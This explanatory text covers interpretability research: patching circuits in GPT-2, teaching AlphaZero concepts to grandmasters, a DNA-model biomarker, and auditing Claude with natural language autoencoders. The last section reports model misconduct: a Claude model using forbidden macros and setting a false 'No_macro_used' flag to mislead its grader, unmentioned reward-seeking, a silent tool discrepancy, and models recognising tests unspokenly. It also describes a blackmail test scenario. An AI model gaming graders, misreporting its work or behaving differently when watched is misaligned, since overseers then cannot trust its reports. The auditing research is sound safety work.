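2. Run it on the corrupted prompt. The score is −2, or about 7 to 1 for "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activation of one chosen component with the stored one. The model recomputes everything that comes later.
4. Measure the new score. Here it is 1, or nearly 3 to 1 for "Mary".

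The normalised effect is the share of the gap that the patch closed:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5

An effect of 0 means the patch left the score unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored the clean score. Values below 0 or above 1 are possible. The effects of different components need not add up to 1. If one head passes its information to another, patching either one alone might give 0.5, and patching both might still give 0.5.

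Activation patching can only reveal what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts call for a name, so a component that only signals "a name comes next" has much the same activation in each, and patching it has no effect. The choice of corrupted prompt therefore partly determines what the experiment tests.

### Twenty-six heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used patching to explain how GPT-2 small handles such sentences, a task they called indirect object identification. They generated sentences by filling 15 templates with names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, the model favoured the right name over the other one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. It gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, because many sentences could also continue with a word that isn't a name. The researchers set out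 to explain only how the model chooses between the two names.

Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of a head, so it can't show whether the head acts on the output directly or through other heads. The team therefore developed path patching, which holds the other heads at their original values and changes only the input to one chosen receiver. They started at the output and worked backwards.

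Three heads in layers 9 and 10 directly raise the model's score for the right name. At the end of the sentence, they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five predicted words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Working backward, the researchers then found four heads that steer these three away from "John", and then heads that detect the repetition of "John".

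| Type of head | Number | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about each word to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", find the first one |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition, using what the previous-token heads copied |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
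| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Contribute little normally, but more when the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads give the clearest example of a feature. Their output contains two pieces of information: which name to avoid, and where its first occurrence is. Wang and colleagues made sentences in which one or both were reversed, and patched in the heads' outputs from those sentences. Reversing the position alone took the score from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now favoured "John". Reversing both took it to −3.16. A simple formula fitted the results with an average error of 7% of the original score:

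score ≈ 2.31P + 0.99T

P is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one. T is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the reversed one. The feature "position of the repeated name" therefore has a clear description, and the researchers measured its causal use.

### Three tests of the circuit

A circuit is a set of connected components said to carry out one task. To test their circuit, Wang and colleagues removed everything outside it and checked whether the circuit could still do the task. They removed a head by replacing its activation with its average over similar sentences about three different people. This deletes information about which name is repeated but keeps what all the sentences share, such as their grammar.

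Their first criterion was faithfulness, meaning only that the circuit alone should perform like the full model. The circuit scored about 3.10 against the model's 3.56, or 87%, but a smaller circuit with only 13 of the 26 heads did about as well.

Completeness is a harder test to pass. A circuit that omits a spare copy of a mechanism can still match the model perfectly. The difference appears only when researchers delete the other copy from both, because the model can then use the spare. Wang and colleagues therefore required the circuit and the model to perform similarly whichever of the circuit's heads they deleted from both. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so they could test only a sample. Deleting random subsets or whole types of head produced small gaps between the circuit and the model. They then searched for larger gaps by building subsets one head at a time. One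 subset produced a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the behaviour they were explaining, so the circuit was incomplete by their own criterion.

Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head, the team found a set of other heads whose removal made that head's contribution visible. Every head passed, but the test was easy to pass, since some heads changed the score by only about 1%.

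When the researchers removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small, the score fell by only 5% because backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model developed these backups because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this. They counted the eight backup heads whose effect was above a 2% cutoff, so the total of 26 heads also depends on that cutoff. They did not explain the role of the MLP layers, although the model could not do the task when they removed all of those layers after the first.

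### What does 87% measure?

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept this circuit fixed and varied how they removed the rest of the model. The circuit's faithfulness score fell when they replaced activations with those from a single other sentence instead of an average, or when they removed heads at every position in the text. It rose when they averaged over more sentences, or when they removed individual connections between heads instead of whole heads.

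The version that best matched the original hypothesis removed connections at specific positions. Its median score was well above 100%, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. The omitted connections must therefore have reduced the full model's preference for the right name on balance, an effect that the explanation does not include.

The result also depends on whether researchers average the scores before or after converting them to percentages. Suppose the full model scores 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit scores 3 and 2. Averaging the scores first gives 2.5 out of 2.5, or 100%, even though the circuit matched the model on neither sentence. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found this problem in the real data, where the percentages for individual sentences varied widely and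 a few were in the tens of thousands.

Some of these choices change the question a researcher is asking about the model. Replacing activations with zeros also destroys the information that a name should come next, while replacing them with averages keeps it. To explain why the model produces a name at all, a researcher should use zeros, and to explain which name it picks, averages. But the order of averaging doesn't change the question about GPT-2, so a conclusion about its mechanism should not depend on it.

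Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, tried to make such results comparable. They define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is a score such as the logit difference, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component removed. This has the same form as the normalised effect. They then split faithfulness into two metrics, because researchers had been using the word for two goals. One metric rewards circuits that do the task well. The other measures how far f is from 1 across many circuit sizes, so that 0 is best. Leaving out the negative name movers could improve a circuit on the first metric and make it worse on the second.

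The benchmark also tests circuits on names and objects that don't appear in the public data. On GPT-2, exact patching, which measures the effect of each connection one at a time, produced circuits that scored 0.02 on the second metric. On the newer model Qwen-2.5, it scored 0.49, not far from the 0.72 of a random circuit. A faster approximation scored 0.03 on GPT-2 and 0.02 on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did worse because it was slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and because the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. They also trained a model to use a known circuit and checked whether each method ranked the true connections above the others. The best method scored 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, and exact patching scored 0.28.

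A follow-up competition produced some improvements, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). One team noticed that some connections seemed to help the task in one sample of sentences and harm it in another. The team's method, which included filtering out these connections, matched or slightly beat the best earlier scores on the name task. The gain was larger on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, where the method scored 0.45, compared with 0.13 for an existing method.

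The task is now less useful for testing AI systems that do interpretability research, because it is so well known that an agent that reports finding the circuit may be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the published circuit, including the types of head, but credits it to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

### A direction that works for the wrong reason

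Patching a whole head shows where information travels, but not which feature carries it. Researchers therefore also patch single directions. For a direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

h_patched = h + (v·h_source − v·h) v

This replaces the part of h that lies along v and keeps the rest.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show how this can go wrong, using a network with three internal numbers. The network computes h = (x, 0, x) from an input x and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first number is not connected to the output. The second is connected but always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

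Patching the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the internal numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. An input of 5 would give the same output, but the patch did not change the third number. Instead, it added half of the difference between the two runs' first numbers to the second number, which the network normally doesn't use.

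Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to look for the "position of the repeated name" feature in the MLP block of layer 8. This method trains a direction so that patching it has the desired effect. Patching the resulting direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the entire block increased that preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers, the reduction was only 13.5%.

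They also looked in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Patching along a direction there reduced the preference for the correct name by 140.7%, so the model now favoured the wrong name on average. The stripped direction still reduced the preference by 127.5%, as expected of a faithful feature.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the Stanford researchers who developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They say that such directions are facts about how networks represent things. They also note that the 46.7% shift changed only 4.2% of predictions, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of this size is still significant, because several components contribute to the prediction and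 three such shifts together would reliably change it.

Wu and colleagues also applied the stripping test to the small network's third number, which is plainly the right answer. The third number failed, because the output rose to only 1.8 instead of 5. But this result depends on leaving the stripped direction at its reduced length. If the direction is rescaled to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, the output is 5 and the third number passes. The misleading direction then passes too, because in a network with a single output, stripping reduces every direction that affects the output to the same one. So although the small network illustrates the problem well, it is a poor test of the proposed remedy.

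The result for the whole block is better evidence for Makelov and colleagues. If replacing everything in the MLP block has little effect, the model probably wasn't using that block to communicate the position. The block could still contain two signals that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because they expect to find such directions in every MLP block between two communicating components. Both teams found the feature in the residual stream after layer 8, where patching one direction produced the predicted answer 70% of the time, compared with 4% in the MLP block.

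The argument matters more for explanation than for control. Someone who only wants GPT-2 to output the other name can use a direction that works through an unused pathway, as long as it keeps working, but that direction doesn't explain how GPT-2 normally chooses the name.

### A circuit, or the circuit

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use causal inference theory to distinguish claims that interpretability papers often conflate. Finding that a set of components produces a behaviour shows that a circuit exists, but not that it is the only one, because a different set might produce the behaviour just as well. It also doesn't show that the model needs these components, as the backup heads illustrate.

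Patching in both directions helps test whether a component is necessary. Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether the component can restore the answer, and copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the model still produces the answer without the original activation. Neither test rules out other circuits. To do that, a researcher would have to define which kinds of mechanism count and then eliminate the alternatives. The model's 144 heads form more than 10⁴³ possible sets, which is too many to check, so any proof that a circuit is unique would have to rest on further assumptions about the model.

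In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. For example, papers often described patching results with phrases such as "the circuit". The researchers inferred the strength of a claim largely from its verbs, so the study is evidence of loose wording but doesn't show that half of the findings are false. They also reject the idea that success on practical tasks can replace this kind of analysis, because that success may not carry over to other inputs.

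Evidence that a mechanism exists is still scientifically valuable. The experiments support the claim that, on these sentence patterns, GPT-2 small detects the repeated name, passes on its position and copies the other name. Several different interventions support each main step. The evidence doesn't justify the broader claim that these 26 heads are how GPT-2 does the task.

### Will it hold on new sentences?

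Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict a failure. If the model works by picking the name that isn't repeated, then repeating both names should cause errors. They repeated Mary's name by inserting a sentence about her having a good day before the one in which John handed over the milk. The model then favoured the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

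This is the paper's most useful result for anyone interested in reliability, because the researchers used their explanation to predict how the model would behave on inputs outside the original data. The result is also modest, since they admit that people could have found these examples without the circuit. On the new sentences, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis didn't cover. Researchers could therefore use the circuit to decide where to look for a failure, but not to determine how often that failure would happen or whether there were others.

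The model also makes mistakes on ordinary versions of the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which studies these errors, reports an accuracy of 79.7%, well below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues measured by comparing only the two names. An account of how the model succeeds on average may not explain its failures, which a reliability check is meant to find.

Findings from one model may also fail to hold in another. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads that directly affected the output, but some of these didn't attend to either name. *What Changed?* (2022) applied the gender-bias method of Vig and colleagues to models before and after training meant to reduce bias. The most important heads were in different layers in different models. Engineers who check only the heads they identified before retraining could therefore miss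 bias that now passes through other heads, so they would have to repeat the patching on the new model.

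## Learning from a model: chess concepts taken from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

Researchers studied InceptionV1 and GPT-2 to explain how the networks work. Researchers can also study a network to learn about its subject, which makes most sense when the network is better at that subject than people are. Chess is convenient for this because programs have long played better than the best humans, and a person's improvement is fairly easy to measure.

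AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses these outputs to explore possible continuations and choose a move. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked inside the network for concepts that chess players already had, and found many. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero represents but people lack, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

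### From a preferred line of play to a vector

A probe needs labelled examples, but nobody can label examples of an unknown concept. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's preferences instead. From a given position, the search produces a line of play that it rates best and others that it rates lower. If AlphaZero prefers the best line because it contains more of some concept, then a direction v that represents the concept should score higher along that line. They therefore looked for the v that solves

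minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z_t⁺ ≥ v·z_t⁻ for every t ≤ T

Here z_t⁺ is the network's activation vector at step t of the best line, z_t⁻ is its counterpart in a worse line, and T is the length of the lines. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, pushes most entries to zero. The zero vector satisfies these conditions, so a working version has to exclude it, for example by requiring each difference to be at least 1.

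Suppose a layer has three neurons. Subtracting the worse line's activations from the best line's gives (3, −2, 1) at the first step and (2, 1, −1) at the second. Only the first neuron is more active in the best line at both steps. The solution with the smallest L1 norm is v = (½, 0, 0), which gives differences of 1.5 and 1.

For good plans that work by preventing something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They skipped pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them could be arbitrary. They also added worse lines that branch off the best line a move or two later, because each extra comparison rules out more vectors.

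Even so, these conditions are easy to satisfy. One of the two layers used has 16,384 entries, and a single position usually gives far fewer inequalities than that, so some vector will nearly always satisfy them, whether or not it represents a concept. Most of the evidence that a vector represents a concept has to come from other positions.

### Teaching a weaker network

The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. At that gap, the stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker one. The disagreements point to things that AlphaZero learned late in training, which are more likely to be complex. They then tested whether each candidate concept was teachable:

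1. Find the concept's prototypes, which are other positions where the same v scores the best line above a worse one.
2. Choose a student. This is the latest saved version of AlphaZero from earlier in training that picks the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
3. Train the student on some of the prototypes, so that its move probabilities become closer to those of the final version.
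4. Test how often the two pick the same move on prototypes left out of the training.

This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts. For those that passed, the student trained for 50 rounds on a small set of prototypes and reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

Any lessons from a stronger player might help, so the researchers trained a control group of students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less on the concept's prototypes than the group trained on prototypes. But the group trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions. Prototypes therefore seem to be better teaching material in general, and only part of their benefit may come from the particular concept.

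### New to people, or only rare in their games?

To check for novelty, Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the AlphaZero network. In the 16,384-entry layer, the activations from human games spanned 7,857 independent directions and those from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269. They took this as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain something extra. For each concept they then calculated

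novelty(v) = E_human(v, k) − E_AZ(v, k)

where E is the squared error left after rebuilding v as well as possible from k of the main directions in one set of games. A positive score means that the directions from AlphaZero's games describe the concept better. They kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would survive the teachability test and 17 or 18 would survive both.

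The score compares games, so it doesn't directly measure what people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely reach positions that call for it. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty in chess is partly subjective, since almost any new idea resembles an old one, such as giving up a piece for long-term advantage. They chose a numerical test to avoid arguing about descriptions, but the result is only indirect evidence that a concept is new to people.

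### Four grandmasters

All four players hold or have held a world championship title. In Phase 1, each player solved four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. In Phase 2, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In Phase 3, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last phases and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the study's preprint, reports that the players worked at home and that the phases took about two hours, one hour and two hours.

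In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose to develop the bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The purpose of this detour becomes clear a few moves later, when White gives up the queen, usually counted as nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. White then stands better because the pawn move has exposed Black's king, but would be losing without the detour.

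| Player | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The journal article gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points. Both this and the preprint's figure of 44% would fit a final score of 7 out of 16. Either way, this player solved just one more puzzle than before.

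The players together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. If the concepts are treated as independent, any whole-number changes that fit this pattern and add up to the total gain of 11 have a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, instead of seven, which is still reasonable evidence that the players did better in Phase 3.

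The study provides much weaker evidence about why the grandmasters improved. No control group studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, although the researchers had run that comparison with the student networks. After an hour of looking at strange but excellent moves, a strong player might simply become more suspicious of natural ones. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that players at this level look for unobvious ideas anyway. That is plausible, but the student networks trained on prototypes also improved on unrelated positions, so people may get a general benefit too. Because each grandmaster studied different concepts, the researchers could have tested each player on concepts taught only to the others. This would have taken more of the players' time but required no more players.

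The scoring also measures agreement with AlphaZero rather than playing strength. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and they rejected matching moves that were based on wrong reasoning. In one case in the preprint, a grandmaster disputed AlphaZero's choice. Agreeing more often with a much stronger player probably indicates better chess, but nobody tested whether the grandmasters went on to win more games.

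*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) lists the study as an example of interpretability research that led to a precise action with demonstrated value. The action was precise, but "demonstrated" overstates the evidence, because the human experiment had only four participants and no control group. Schut and colleagues themselves call it a proof of concept.

### When nobody has a name for the concept

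AlphaZero's concepts came without labels, so there was no description to check. Schut and colleagues described the concept in the bishop puzzle roughly as White using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of its own pieces. They warned that their explanations may not fully capture the concepts. In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king. They admitted it is not obvious what the two puzzles have in common.

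The grandmasters learned from examples and never saw the description of the concept, so a wrong description would not affect their scores. One player went from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4 on this concept. If that gain is real, the concept helped the player even though nobody can say with confidence what it is.

The lessons could also work even if AlphaZero doesn't use the vector v to choose its moves, because v was used only to select the puzzles, and the solutions came from AlphaZero's search. For example, v might track a property that often accompanies good manoeuvres but has no influence on AlphaZero's moves, like the second number in the two-number model described earlier. The puzzles could still be similar enough for a student to learn from them. Teachability therefore shows that the puzzles have something useful in common, but not that AlphaZero uses v. To test whether it does, researchers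 have to change the activations. Schut and colleagues report a test of this kind in the preprint, in which they amplified concept vectors inside the network.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test of whether a person has grasped a machine's concept. The person guesses whether the concept is present in a new position x, and the researcher compares the guess with the value f(x) computed from the machine. This separates recognising a concept from finding the right move, which the grandmaster study combined. A player might recognise a concept and still miss the move, or find the move for some other reason.

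Verbal explanations can be tested in a similar way. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) score an explanation of a chess move by how well its ideas carry over to new positions. Leading language models did poorly, often because they described surface details of the board. With the researchers' own method, BinProp, the same models look for properties that appear in one continuation but not in another, much as Schut and colleagues contrasted lines of play. This nearly tripled the average score. An explanation that scores well gives people an idea they can reuse, though the chess engine may have chosen its move for other reasons.

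*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) extends the teaching test to science in general. In the strongest version of the test, scientists taught by an AI system must solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that they could not before. This is harder to arrange outside games, because there is no equivalent of AlphaZero to check the answers against.

### From a model's features to a blood test

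Biologists have begun to apply the same tools to models trained on scientific data, but so far they have mostly recovered known facts. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) describes SAEs trained on protein models, with features that correspond to well-established concepts such as binding sites. These matches suggest that the method works, but biologists learn nothing new about proteins from them.

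Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines Pleiades, a model that Prima Mente trained on human DNA and on methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente added a classifier that uses Pleiades' representations to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. The classifier's training data came from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

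Probes could recover both methylation and fragment length from the model's last layer. To find out which the classifier relied on, Goodfire trained an SAE and estimated each feature's contribution from how sensitive the prediction was to it. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. This was surprising because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, not to fragment length.

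Goodfire then tested the idea without Pleiades. The researchers calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, giving 2,478 measurements. They kept the 11 that were most consistently informative in the training group and fitted a simple classifier to them. The classifier scored 0.78 on 25 people from a separate study, meaning it would rank a random patient above a random healthy person 78% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5.

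| Information used | Score on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

People in the second group differed from those in the first in age and in how they were diagnosed, so this was a more demanding check than holding back part of the original data. But the group had only 25 people. The fragment-length score is probably better than guessing, while the intervals for length and methylation overlap too much to show which is the better marker. On data from Parkinson's patients, the final classifier scored 0.51. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's, but it could also mean that the classifier generalizes poorly to a third dataset.

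Unlike the chess concepts, fragment length has a name, and anyone with a blood sample and the right equipment can measure it. The finding could therefore hold up even if Goodfire has misread how Pleiades works. Goodfire may also be right that Pleiades relies on fragment length, as the pneumonia model relied on asthma, but the lengths might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. Goodfire acknowledges this and describes its contribution as a way of deciding which hypotheses to test first. A test on larger groups is under way. If the result holds, fragment length could help with diagnosis before anybody knows why it changes. Finding out why will take experiments on cells rather than more work on Pleiades.

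## Auditing a model before release: reading what Claude does not say

Anyone can test a lesson from AlphaZero in a game, but a safety auditor can't directly test how a model will behave after release, because nobody can list in advance all the situations it will encounter. Auditors therefore invent risky situations and watch what the model does. This works only if the model behaves as it would in real ones.

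In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to retire it and is having an affair. The test measures whether Claude tries to blackmail him. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning contained no sign that it suspected a test. But when researchers translated its activations into English, the translation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

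If the translation is right, this is an example of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. Auditors can read any suspicion that appears in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts, but they need another method to detect suspicions that don't appear there.

The translation came from a natural language autoencoder (NLA). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method and how Anthropic used it to audit Opus 4.6 before release.

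### From an activation to text and back

Like an SAE, an NLA squeezes an activation through a narrow middle stage and then tries to rebuild it. In an SAE the middle stage is a short list of active features, and in an NLA it is a passage of English. An NLA has two modules, which both start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbaliser (AV) takes an activation h from one position in a text and writes an explanation z. The activation reconstructor (AR) sees only z and outputs an estimate ĥ = AR(z). Training repeats these steps:

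1. Run the model under study on ordinary text and record activations from one layer, about two-thirds of the way through.
2. Have the AV write explanations of each activation.
3. Have the AR turn each explanation into an estimate, and give the explanation the score −‖h − AR(z)‖².
4. Use reinforcement learning to make the AV more likely to write explanations that score well.
5. Adjust the AR's parameters so that its estimates move closer to the real activations.

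The AV needs reinforcement learning because its output is a string of words. Feature visualisation can change a pixel slightly and check whether the score improves, but a word can't be changed slightly into another word. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only the score of each finished passage.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report how well an NLA does as the fraction of variance explained:

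FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An NLA that always output the average would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

If the modules start as plain copies of the model, the AV writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from a late layer as input. The researchers therefore trained both modules on summaries first. They asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to read passages of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Training on these summaries alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

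### Why a good reconstruction can have a false description

The score compares h with ĥ and ignores what the text means. Suppose the AV wrote "a cake recipe" whenever the activation came from a legal contract, and "a legal contract" whenever it came from a cake recipe. If the AR learned the same swap, the reconstruction would be just as good as before. More generally, let π be any one-to-one relabelling of texts. If the AV writes π(z) instead of z, and the AR undoes π before it reads, the error is unchanged:

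‖h − AR(π⁻¹(π(z)))‖² = ‖h − AR(z)‖²

True descriptions are therefore only one of a huge number of equally good solutions. The initial training on summaries steers the AV towards readable text, and a penalty discourages it from drifting too far. In early experiments without the summaries, some NLAs began to produce garbled text while their reconstruction scores kept rising.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the two modules shared a private code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information is in the meaning of the text rather than its exact wording. But this test would not catch the swap of contracts and cakes, because an explanation about cakes is still about cakes after translation. Catching the swap requires comparing the explanation with something already known, such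 as the text the model was reading.

This comparison found many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. An error like this probably makes the reconstruction only slightly worse, since a passage that names the chronicle would produce a similar activation. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved. Claims about the theme of a text were more often true than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions were more reliable than those that appeared once.

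These checks only cover claims about the input. An auditor mostly wants to know about the model's own state, such as whether it suspects a test, which can't be checked against any text. The AV is a capable language model, so it might infer something plausible that the activation does not contain. A linear probe is much less able to do this. The summaries used at the start were also one model's guesses about what another might be thinking, which could have taught the AV to produce similarly convincing guesses.

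### What the auditors found

Because of these problems, the auditors mostly used NLAs to suggest explanations, which they then checked by other means.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA text referred to Russian well before the answer began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They guessed that the training data contained prompts translated into English alongside answers left in the original language, and they found such examples. This is the most convincing result of the audit because the evidence in the training data doesn't depend on the NLA. It was also useful because a company can correct faulty training data.

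In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool to do a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA text suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on that instead of the tool. The researchers then traced the answer with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. A feature for "ends in 91" was active before the tool ran and outweighed one for "ends in 92". The NLA text also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave the answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch without planning to deceive.

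A more worrying example came from the audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview. A training task forbade macros (small automated routines), but the model used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. According to the NLA text, this was a trick to mislead whoever graded the task. Anthropic describes the case as the model thinking about how to avoid detection. The false variable is suspicious even without an NLA, but it doesn't show whether the model represented a grader.

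Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied that question in Opus 4.6 with a simpler task. A user asked for an odd number, while the system prompt hinted that even numbers earned a reward. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA text did. The researchers edited that text so that even numbers were penalised instead, and calculated

Δ = AR(z_edited) − AR(z)

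They then added a multiple of Δ to the model's activations at one position in the prompt. This made Opus 4.6 give odd numbers more often than adding a random direction did, which is evidence that the model causally uses the direction Δ. This evidence is limited because the model's behaviour on this task was brittle and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Measuring unspoken evaluation awareness

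To measure evaluation awareness, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and used the NLA to generate an explanation for each token. They counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 explanations. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grading model 97% of the time.

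The researchers tried this on seven alignment tests and nine capability tests. On 10 of the 16, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware of being tested, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the work, reports a rate of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1% for conversations on claude.ai.

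The 5% cutoff comes from ordinary use of the company's coding tool, where two of 50 transcripts (4%) counted as aware. Both were conversations about designing tests. With 50 transcripts, the true rate in ordinary coding could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Tests that scored just above 5% are therefore weak evidence, but 26% is well outside that range.

Nobody can observe directly whether a model suspects a test, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect the suspicion:

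- Real conversations should arouse less suspicion than tests, and they did score lower.
- Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic, for example by turning an exam question on chemistry into a message from someone in a laboratory. Scores fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise.
- The researchers added a steering vector for "this is a test" to the model's activations. Scores rose on all six tests they tried, and fell when they subtracted the vector.

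The steering result is the least surprising, because adding the idea of a test to the activations should make that idea easier to read from them. The rewritten prompts are better evidence because the researchers changed only the input.

The grader also defined awareness broadly. For SWE-bench, it accepted the phrase "Consistent with swebench task format", but a model can recognise the format of a famous benchmark without concluding that it is being tested. The phrase from the blackmail test, about a scenario designed to manipulate the model, is closer to what auditors worry about.

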